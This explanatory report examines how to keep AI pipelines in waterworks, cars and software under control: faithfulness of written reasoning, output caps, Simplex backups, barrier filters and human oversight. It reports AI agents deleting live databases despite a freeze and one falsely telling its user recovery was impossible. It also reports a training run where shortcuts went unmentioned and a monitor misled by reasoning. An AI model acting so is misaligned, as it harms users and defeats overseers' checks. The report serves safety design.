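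AutoVLA's text usually matched its path but had little influence on it, so an engineer who checked only for agreement would have wrongly concluded that the text controlled the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text had more influence on its path but often didn't match it. An alarm for disagreement would have sounded in more than half of the scenes where its text gave a direction.

The results were more encouraging when Manalu and colleagues changed the scene. After they erased the object that a model had named, the object no longer appeared in the model's new reasoning. But the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one case the text changed from nudging right to nudging left, and the path stayed about the same.

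Other experiments mostly found similar results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons into the same scene, for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration. The paths were nearly identical whenever the model could see the road or had a record of its own motion. It found no measurable influence of the text on Alpamayo-1.5, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.1 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured. The results may differ because the teams inserted the text differently. Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, with an annotator judging the reasoning. The paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

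Full faithfulness isn't obviously good for passengers. If the text wrongly sends the car left, towards a truck, a model that steers by its camera input instead is safer. In the strictest version that Foutter and colleagues define, the path depends only on the last step of the written reasoning, so anything that step leaves out cannot affect the steering. "Nudge right", for example, does not specify how far. Such a model would again have a real boundary between reasoning and steering, but it would also lose information there, which is why engineers removed the boundaries in the first place.

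### When training acts on the explanation

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (gaming the grading instead of doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

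Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

An engineer counting only the mentions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the shortcuts increased in number as fast as their signs did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

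This was one small run on a language model, not a car, so it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But the same thing could happen wherever training rewards a model for explanations that reviewers like. A carmaker that did this might improve the explanations without changing the driving. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

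Training a model's written reasoning can sometimes help. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to admit when a hint in the question had influenced it, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following such hints. Undetected shortcuts made up 6 percent of its responses, compared with 88 percent without the first step. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for reasoning that was consistent and fitted the scene. The model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to rare, artificially altered scenes. This result is more persuasive than a high consistency score because it shows whether behaviour changes when the scene does.

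A checker that reads the explanation can also be misled by it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in the records of another. The checker missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison covered or why the checker got worse, and in other tests seeing the reasoning helped. Still, the result is a reason to have a checker judge the action against the sensor data before it sees the driver's reasons.

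### Criteria for the choice

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* offers a scoring framework that weighs factors such as available data, computing power and dense traffic. The framework recommended a modular design for Boss and Apollo, which are modular. It also weakly favoured a modular design for ALVINN and Nvidia's PilotNet, which are end-to-end, and recommended a hybrid for Roach, which is purely end-to-end. These comparisons show how well the framework predicts what engineers built, but not whether they chose the safer design. That depends more on how much harm an error could do and how people would discover it.

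A single network is easy to justify when its worst error would do little harm. If the waterworks used one to decide when to run its pumps on cheaper night-time electricity, and protected the tank levels separately, a mistake would only raise the electricity bill. An error in the chlorine dose can make people ill, so for dosing it is worth giving up some efficiency to keep the estimate of chlorine demand visible.

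Boundaries also make it easier to assign fault, especially when several firms supply the parts. If one network takes in every input and outputs a dose, the probe's maker and the model's supplier can each blame the other. A log of the demand estimate would often show which part was at fault. A company that builds the whole system still needs to find faults to repair them, but it can look for them by replaying recorded sensor data with one input changed. A sentence written by the model is poor evidence of fault unless tests like those of Manalu and colleagues have shown that the sentence controls the action.

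A lost boundary matters less if the output can be checked independently, without knowing how the network produced it. The waterworks can check for too much chlorine using the tank formula and a record of what the pump delivered. Checking for too little is harder because dirt uses up chlorine, so it requires a separate meter or a laboratory test.

A car's path is harder still to judge. Physical limits on braking and turning are easy to check, but whether a path is safe depends on where people are. An independent checker therefore needs its own way of detecting them, preferably with different sensors and training data. The carmaker must then build and maintain a second perception system, and loses much of the simplicity that made a single network attractive.

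## Limiting what the model can command

An independent checker is expensive to build, so it helps if engineers reduce what it must check by limiting what the model can command. Most such limits work regardless of how the model reached its output. A pump controller that rejects doses above 5 mg/L does so whether the command results from a fouled probe, a poisoned document or a faulty update.

### Six limits, from simplest to strongest

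| Limit | At the waterworks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | The model's account can read data but change nothing | An operator types in a bad recommendation |
| Fixed list of permitted actions | The model can send a dose, pause dosing or hand over to the operator | A permitted action carries a bad value |
| Cap on values | No dose above 5 mg/L | The dose is wrong but below the cap |
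| Cap on the rate of change | No increase faster than 0.1 mg/L per minute | The dose creeps to a wrong value |
| Delayed or reversible execution | An unusual dose waits two minutes on the operator's screen | Nobody notices in time |
| Independent override | A cutoff with its own probe stops the pump | The cutoff fails, or stopping causes harm |

Removing write access is simple, but it rules out closed-loop operation. The other limits suit models that have to act, and they work best together. The override is the strongest because it can still work when all the others have failed.

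Each limit has to be enforced outside the model, where the model's account cannot change it. Writing "never exceed 5 mg/L" in an LLM's instructions does not enforce the limit if the account can still send a command for 6 mg/L.

A list of permitted actions also has to account for combinations. Closing a tank's inlet and opening its drain may each be harmless, but doing both empties the tank. The list can prevent this by making one action unavailable while the other is in effect.

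Delaying a command is practical only when the process can wait. Holding an unusual dose at the waterworks for two minutes does little harm, but a car has to brake immediately. Reversal works best for software, where a deleted file can be restored from a copy. Chlorine already in the tank can only be diluted with fresh water, which takes time.

### Checking each setpoint

Industrial control systems already check the values that operators type in, and Hoffman's SANS report recommends similar checks on AI-generated setpoints. Help Net Security lists four: reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and require a person to sign off on safety-related changes. The waterworks could apply them like this:

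| Check | Rule | If the model breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Dose between 0 and 5 mg/L | Reject the value and keep the last accepted dose |
| Rate of change | At most 0.1 mg/L per minute upwards | Move towards the new dose at the permitted rate |
| Normal range | Dose between 1.5 and 3.5 mg/L | Carry out the command and alert the operator |
| Safety-related change | Any change to the cap, the alarms or the choice of probe | Wait for the operator's approval |

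The waterworks' pump can deliver 10 mg/L without damage, so a check against equipment limits alone would have allowed the overdose in the bucket accident. The 5 mg/L cap protects the people who drink the water, and the engineer has to work out that limit from the treatment process.

The cap is set above the 4 mg/L limit because the cap applies to the dose, while the limit applies to the chlorine left in the water. If dirt in the river water uses up 2.5 mg/L, a dose of 4.5 mg/L leaves the usual 2 mg/L in the tank, and a cap of 4 mg/L would prevent that dose. An operator may also have a good reason to exceed the limit itself. The limit matches the US maximum, which the Illinois General Assembly's *TITLE 35* repeats in state rules. But the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules (EPA, 2014) let a utility raise chlorine levels in its pipes to deal with specific contamination, such as from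 a broken main, as far and for as long as public health requires.

With the dose cap, the bucket accident would have been harmless, because the tank would have reached about 3.2 mg/L instead of 5.1 in the 15 minutes the probe was out. Adding the rate cap would have kept it to about 2.3 mg/L. The dose cap doesn't prevent every overdose, because dosing clean water at a constant 5 mg/L eventually brings the whole tank to 5, but it slows the rise and gives operators longer to respond.

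The rate cap can delay a necessary increase in the dose. If a storm suddenly makes the river dirtier and the dose needs to rise by 2 mg/L, the pump takes 20 minutes to reach the new dose. The engineer should set the cap per minute, not per command, because a cap of 0.1 mg/L per command would allow a change of 1.2 mg/L per minute if the model sent a command every five seconds.

Rejecting an out-of-range value is usually safer than replacing it with the nearest permitted value. Suppose a misplaced decimal point turns a dose of 2.0 mg/L into 20 mg/L. A controller that trims the value to the 5 mg/L cap delivers 5 mg/L, while one that rejects it continues at the last accepted dose. That dose becomes outdated if the rejections continue, so repeated rejections should raise an alarm. The log should record both the dose the model requested and the one the pump delivered. Otherwise, engineers who train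 the next model on the log could teach it that 20 mg/L left the tank normal.

### Switching to a backup controller

A fixed cap applies the same limit in every situation, even though a command that is safe in one can be fatal in another. A vehicle can safely hold a speed of 20 metres per second with 100 metres of clear road ahead, but not with only 20 metres.

The Simplex architecture combines an advanced controller, which performs well but has no safety guarantee, with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A monitor switches between them depending on the situation. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while the system was running. It also suits learned models. Complete verification of realistic learned pipelines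 is still infeasible, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), but with Simplex, engineers can leave the model unverified if they can verify the backup and the monitor.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still keep the system safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, the backup brakes at 6 m/s², and 0.3 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The car needs

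20² / (2 × 6) + 20 × 0.3 = 33.3 + 6 = 39.3 metres

to stop. The monitor can leave the model in control as long as the obstacle is farther away than that, and must switch to the backup at 39.3 metres at the latest. If the monitor checks only every tenth of a second and the 0.3 seconds do not include this interval, the car may travel another 2 metres before the switch, so the distance should be 41.3 metres. The distance also grows quickly with speed. At 30 m/s it is 84 metres.

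The switching rule depends on the process, so engineers have to design it for each system. At the waterworks, the backup could be a controller that always doses 2 mg/L. If the pipe from the pump to the tank holds five minutes' worth of water, the tank will still receive water at the model's last dose for five minutes after the switch. If that dose was 5 mg/L, then by the tank formula the monitor has to switch before the tank reaches about 3.8 mg/L. If the pump could deliver 10 mg/L, the monitor would have to switch at about 2.9 mg/L, much closer to the normal 2 mg/L. The dose cap therefore also lets the monitor leave the model in control more of the time.

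The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the model. If it returns control as soon as the concentration in the tank falls below 3.8 mg/L, control may switch back and forth between the two controllers every few minutes. A lower threshold for switching back, such as 3 mg/L, avoids this.

It is hard to verify a backup controller for every situation, and a monitor that can rely on its backup in only a few situations will switch to it early and often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by giving mobile robots several backup controllers and checking during operation which ones can recover from the current state. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples.

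### Adjusting each command with a control barrier function

A safety filter can also leave the model in control and correct only its dangerous commands. One way to build such a filter uses a control barrier function, which is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the upper chlorine limit, a suitable choice is

h = 4 − C

where C is the concentration in the tank. At 2 mg/L, h is 2, and at the limit it is 0.

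The filter permits a command only if h does not fall too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. The rate at which h may fall shrinks as h does, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt). For a system that starts in a safe state, that product is never negative, so the system remains safe.

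In the tank, C changes at (D − C)/30 per minute, so h changes at −(D − C)/30. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes

D ≤ 12 − 2C

When the tank is at its normal 2 mg/L, the filter permits a dose of up to 8 mg/L, so the 5 mg/L cap sets the maximum. The filter starts to lower that maximum once the tank passes 3.5 mg/L. It permits a dose of 4.4 mg/L when the tank is at 3.8 mg/L, and 4 mg/L when the tank is at 4 mg/L, which holds the tank exactly at the limit.

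The filter then selects the permitted command nearest to the model's command. If the model outputs 3 mg/L when the maximum is 4.4, the filter changes nothing. If it outputs 5, the pump delivers 4.4. For a car, the filter might select the smallest combined change to steering and braking that satisfies the condition. A range check should still come first, because the permitted command nearest to an absurd one is at the limit of what is safe.

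Jäger and colleagues compare the two approaches. A safety filter must solve an optimisation problem while the system runs, and it can cause chattering, in which the command switches rapidly between values. A Simplex design avoids that calculation, but it lets the model operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof that h never becomes negative depends on the filter receiving the true state. If a fouled probe registers only 80 percent of the chlorine, a tank at almost 4.4 mg/L appears to be at 3.5, and the filter still permits a dose of 5.

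The physical model also has to be accurate. On a wet road, the car's backup may brake at only 3 m/s², which increases the stopping distance from 39.3 to 72.7 metres. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure switches to the backup 33 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h.

The barrier condition does not by itself account for the actuators' limits. The pump can stop adding chlorine but cannot remove any. If an operator's mistake has brought the tank above 6 mg/L, the condition requires a negative dose, which the pump cannot deliver.

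Sometimes no available command is safe. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car can't stop in time, and there may be no room to steer around her. Two safety conditions can also conflict, such as when the car must brake for an obstacle but a truck is following too closely.

The filter still has to send a command to the brakes. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) treats the actuator limits as fixed and lets the filter relax the safety conditions it learns from data. The calculation then always produces a command, but the safety guarantee no longer applies when the filter has relaxed a condition. An engineer assessing such a filter should ask how often it relaxes the conditions and whether it raises an alarm when it does.

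### Tests on robots

Recent tests show that filters can prevent many accidents but not all. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter on robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Collisions fell from 65.6 to 27.3 percent of episodes, and the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task safely rose from 29.4 to 50.4 percent. Overall task success was 62.9 percent without the filter and 61.4 percent with it, which was not a statistically significant difference, although the test could not rule out a loss of more than 3 points. Under a stricter definition that counted only recorded contact with the hazard, collisions fell from 53.9 to 13.2 percent. By either measure, the remaining collision rate would be unacceptable around people.

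A delivery robot did better with stationary obstacles. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), it completed all ten runs with each of two learned barrier filters, although the filters were trained only on synthetic warehouse data. Without a filter, the best planner completed seven of ten runs and the others at most four. With so few runs, the best planner's three failures could be due to chance. If adding a filter made no difference, all three would still fall in the unfiltered runs about one time in ten. *ORN-CBF* (2025) appears to report the same test, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

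The barrier value sometimes became slightly negative during those runs, perhaps because of measurement noise or an inaccurate model of the robot. No guarantee applied at those moments. The robot avoided collisions because the engineers had made the obstacles larger in software than in reality, and because the filter quickly corrected the robot's course. A physical margin like this leaves the robot less room to move but protects against errors that the proof assumes don't occur.

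*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* reports the clearest result. Its filter removed every unsafe episode from a fast racing task without lowering the success rate, and it ran more than 100 times a second on one processor core. Transfer to physical hardware, the limits of tyre friction and deadlock remain open problems. In deadlock, the filter keeps the vehicle safe by leaving it stuck in front of an obstacle.

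### Keeping the last layer independent

The last protective layer has to work when everything before it has failed, so it should share as little as possible with the model. If they shared a probe, one fault could disable both, as with the high-chlorine alarm described earlier. Sharing software or credentials is just as dangerous but harder to see on a plant diagram.

Two computers that run the same program will make the same mistake at the same time. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, describes this problem in the digital controls of nuclear plants, where the main concern among failures with a shared cause is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to build the backup systems differently. For learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor. At the waterworks,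 a second copy of the dosing model would be a poor check on the first. A simple relay that cuts the pump's power at a set chlorine reading would be much better.

Shared credentials let anyone who gains control of the model or steals an engineer's password also disable the protection. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* warns that credentials shared between office and industrial networks let attackers move from one to the other.

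The Triton malware, which came to light in 2017, targeted the safety controllers at an industrial plant. These controllers bring the process to a safe state when it becomes dangerous. CISA's guidance lists Triton, under its other name Trisis, among malware built for industrial systems. Triton did not involve AI, but whether or not a plant uses AI, an attacker who can reprogram its safety controllers can remove its last protection before interfering with the process. The operators may not find out until they need that protection.

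The waterworks' cutoff should therefore have its own probe and wiring and no account on the plant's network. A technician would change its settings with a physical key at the cabinet. This is inconvenient because every adjustment requires a visit and the crew has another probe to clean. The crew should clean the two probes on different days so that one mistake cannot affect both.

### When software agents deleted live data

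An AI agent can cause the same kind of accident on a computer system. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. But the agent still had write access to the database, so the freeze depended on the agent following its instructions.

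The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration, though Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. It also reports that Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and live operation.

Replit has since separated the test and live databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads from a copy. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because its changes to the test database's structure carry over when a user publishes an app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning.

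A later case did more damage to a working business. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the live database with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud host. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

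In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account of how one call could do this. While working on an unrelated task, the agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but its design did not make the right choice obvious. Its website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but a deletion request sent directly by software took effect at once.

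The difference had already caused trouble for a customer who, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), asks Railway to recover data deleted on 13 April. An employee replies that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made through the website. After the PocketOS case, Railway applied the window to both routes, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

Several limits could have contained the two accidents:

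| Limit | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Write access only to a separate test database | A token limited to the test environment |
| Delay | A waiting period before any deletion took effect | The 48-hour delay that the website already had |
| Backup | One existed and worked, despite what the agent told Lemkin | Railway recovered the data, but its website first showed the backups as unavailable |

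The permission limit would have been the best protection in both cases because it would have prevented the deletion. The other two limits make recovery possible, but restoring a database doesn't help a customer who was at the rental desk while it was missing. A cap on actions per minute would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent needed only one action to delete the data. If a single action can destroy everything, designers should either leave it off the agent's list of allowed actions or require a separate credential that the agent cannot reach.

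Railway's newer interface gives agents only predefined tools and short-lived access. This limits an agent that uses the interface, but an agent that finds a powerful token on the same machine can bypass it, as happened at PocketOS. Abdelwahab, who recommends the interface, overstates the protection in concluding that these limits mean an agent cannot "go rogue".

Backups also need testing. In October 2026 an AI agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor", not AI. After another agent deleted the database of the course provider DataTalks.Club, its owner added deletion protection, more backups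 and a daily test that they could be restored. None of these measures changed the agent, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a little-used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before the office reopens. A company with nobody on duty at weekends needs a longer delay or an immediate alert.

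*GURU* applies the Simplex idea to agents. A rules engine monitors an agent's output, and validated software takes over when that output breaks a rule. This works well for tasks that a trusted program can also do, such as calculating a spacecraft's path, but less well for open-ended office work, where the only backup may be to do nothing and call a person.

### What tight limits cost

Limits can reduce the benefit of using AI. A plant is often cheapest to run close to its operating limits, because heating, cooling and chemicals cost money, and every safety margin keeps the model away from that point. An office agent that needs approval for each change may save no time.

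Limits do not always reduce performance much. Google's cooling system became much more efficient even within its narrow operating range, and the racing robot's success rate did not fall. The waterworks can measure its own loss of performance by logging every command that a limit blocks or changes. The loss is small if the limits affect one command in a thousand, but if they affect one in five, either the model is performing badly or the limits are wrong, and an engineer should find out which.

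A limit that blocks the right action in an emergency is a more serious problem. Suppose a flood makes the river so dirty that the water uses up 4 mg/L of chlorine. Keeping 2 mg/L in the tank then requires a dose of 6 mg/L, but the cap allows only 5 mg/L, which leaves 1 mg/L. In a car, a cap on how fast the steering can turn may prevent a swerve that would have saved someone. Limits that depend on the situation, such as a barrier function, handle these cases better than fixed caps, but only the cases their designers included.

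For the rest, someone has to be able to lift the limit. The waterworks could let the operator on duty raise the dose cap to 8 mg/L for one hour after testing the water by hand, and the old cap would then return automatically. Staff should practise this, because new security rules can get in the way of emergency access. CISA's guidance on zero trust, a security approach that checks every request for access, lists emergency override as an area with a high risk of disruption. The model's account should not be able to raise the cap, however convincing its reasons. Otherwise, anyone who could get a false contamination report into the model's inputs could use it to raise the cap.

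## Deciding where people review, supervise and take over

The operator who raises the dose cap during a flood can protect the town only if she sees that there is too little chlorine, works out that the dirty river is the cause, has permission to change the cap, and does so before unsafe water reaches the taps. Anyone whose job is to catch a pipeline's mistakes depends on all four of these conditions.

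| Condition | How it can fail at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| The person can see the fault | Her display shows the same fouled probe that misled the model |
| She understands it | She blames the river for a low reading when the probe is in a bucket |
| She has authority to act | Only the supplier can switch the model off |
| She has enough time | The tank passes its limit before she has finished |

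Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed, has the means to take it, and is given enough time by her organisation. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

### The time available at the waterworks

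Available time runs from the start of a fault to the last moment when someone can prevent the harm. The tank formula gives this time. With a false dose of 10 mg/L, as in the bucket accident, the concentration in the tank rises from its normal 2 mg/L to the 4 mg/L limit in 8.6 minutes. If the pump controller caps the dose at 5 mg/L, the concentration after t minutes is 5 − 3e^(−t/30) mg/L and reaches the limit at t = 30 ln 3, or 33 minutes.

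Suppose the operator needs 4 minutes to notice the fault, 5 to diagnose it and 2 to correct the pump, so 11 in all.

| Highest dose the pump will deliver | Time until the tank passes 4 mg/L | Concentration after 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg/L (no cap) | 8.6 minutes | 4.5 mg/L |
| 8 mg/L (cap raised for a flood) | 12.2 minutes | 3.8 mg/L |
| 5 mg/L (normal cap) | 33 minutes | 2.9 mg/L |

She is more than two minutes late without the cap but has 22 minutes to spare with it, although her skill and her screen are the same. If the river clears while the emergency cap is still in force, the middle row applies and she has about a minute to spare, so somebody should watch the dose closely for that hour.

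A long pipe between the pump and the tank gives the operator no extra time, because overdosed water already in the pipe still reaches the tank. It can also delay her. If the pipe holds five minutes' worth of water, a probe in the tank shows nothing unusual for the first five minutes, and an operator who relies on the probe finishes after 16 minutes instead of 11. An alarm on the dose would sound at once, and it would also work in the bucket accident, when the probe's reading is useless.

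The 11 minutes are an assumption. A real waterworks would have to measure them, preferably at night and without warning the operator.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such measurements can disappoint. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which is the hardest and least predictable work. Operators also have to watch a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than they do. Their skills fade from lack of practice, yet when the machine fails they have to take over a process in an unusual state. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

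*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. A person overseeing an agent has to follow its plan, tool calls and output, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. The paper reports that experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Some of the evidence it cites for lasting harm to people's thinking is weak, including programmers' accounts of their own boredom and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays. Neither is strong evidence about control rooms. Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on this evidence, since a skill can decline from lack of practice alone.

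How badly these problems affect a pipeline depends on what the person has to do.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Where it suits | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Confirms each action before it happens | Few, slow, serious actions | Approving without checking |
| Supervision | Watches, and intervenes when something looks wrong | Faults that develop slowly and visibly | Attention fades |
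| Takeover on request | Does other work until the system asks for help | Systems that can recognise their own limits early | The request comes late, or many come together |

### Approving each action

When a system needs approval to act, nothing happens until a person agrees, but the protection this gives depends on the share of harmful requests that people reject. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of the permission requests they see. An approval rate can't show that share, because the same 93 percent could come from users who click without reading or from users who read every request and find 7 percent of them faulty.

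Experiments can plant errors to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 percent. The test was small, and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

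The waterworks could run the same test on itself. Over a quarter, it could add 40 wrong doses to the approval requests, with software that stopped them from reaching the pump. If the operators rejected 30, it would know that approval catches about three in four errors of that kind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors like this and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining. They also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review, because if reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, people may have stopped reading the requests. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. Staff who know about the timing can also learn to wait before clicking.

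Other remedies change the task. The operator could write down her own dose before she sees the model's, which would stop the model's number from anchoring her judgement. An agent could present a finished batch of related changes for one careful review instead of interrupting 30 times. Software could check whatever doesn't need judgement, such as whether a dose is in range. Some research supports each remedy, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them together, and they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

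They also warn of a longer-term danger if developers use approvals as training data. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training can teach the agent to write confident summaries that leave out awkward details, making later approvals even less reliable. This is a prediction, not a measured effect, but it is a good reason to keep unaudited approvals out of the training data.

Users often choose to stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rose above 40 percent as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising the agent, which may be a sensible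 use of their attention as long as they can see and reverse its mistakes.

### Supervising a system that rarely fails

People who supervise a system have to stay alert for events that rarely happen. Norman Mackworth measured how quickly this alertness declines in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), a study prompted by wartime radar operators missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key when it made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half-hour. The double steps came about 12 times per half-hour, far more often than a good AI pipeline fails.

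In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) therefore argues against constant monitoring. If a system needs frequent correction, its owner should replace or reconfigure it. Otherwise people should intervene only on particular occasions, and the system should make that easy. His example is a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it while small children pass, steer it by hand around tree roots, or tell it to keep farther from obstacles this one time. Each intervention ends by itself, so nobody has to remember to undo it. The dose cap that returns to 5 mg/L after an hour works the same way.

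This approach requires something to alert the person when an occasion arises. In the best-documented fatal failure of supervision, nothing did so in time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

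| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looks up at about 1 second before impact |
| 1.2 | Recognises that she is in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Receives no alert |
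| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, but each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

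Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If the emergency remained after that second and the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard even to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to do that. It had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

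The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. Recordings show that she looked down for 34 percent of the driving time, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The investigators attributed her inattention to her personal phone.

But they also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing causes. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and its camera facing her could have shown a supervisor where she was looking. A company can't rely on people watching as its main protection if it can predict that they will stop.

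She met two of the four conditions, since she had been trained to take over and had full authority to do so. But she did not see the danger until it was too late, and the system first alerted her 0.2 seconds before the crash. Afterward, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow maximum braking to reduce an impact. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on.

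### Taking over on request

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had announced that it was disengaging, and the same operator took control 3 seconds later. That takeover request worked because the system had detected that she needed to take over. In the crash, it did not detect this until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then took another second to alert her.

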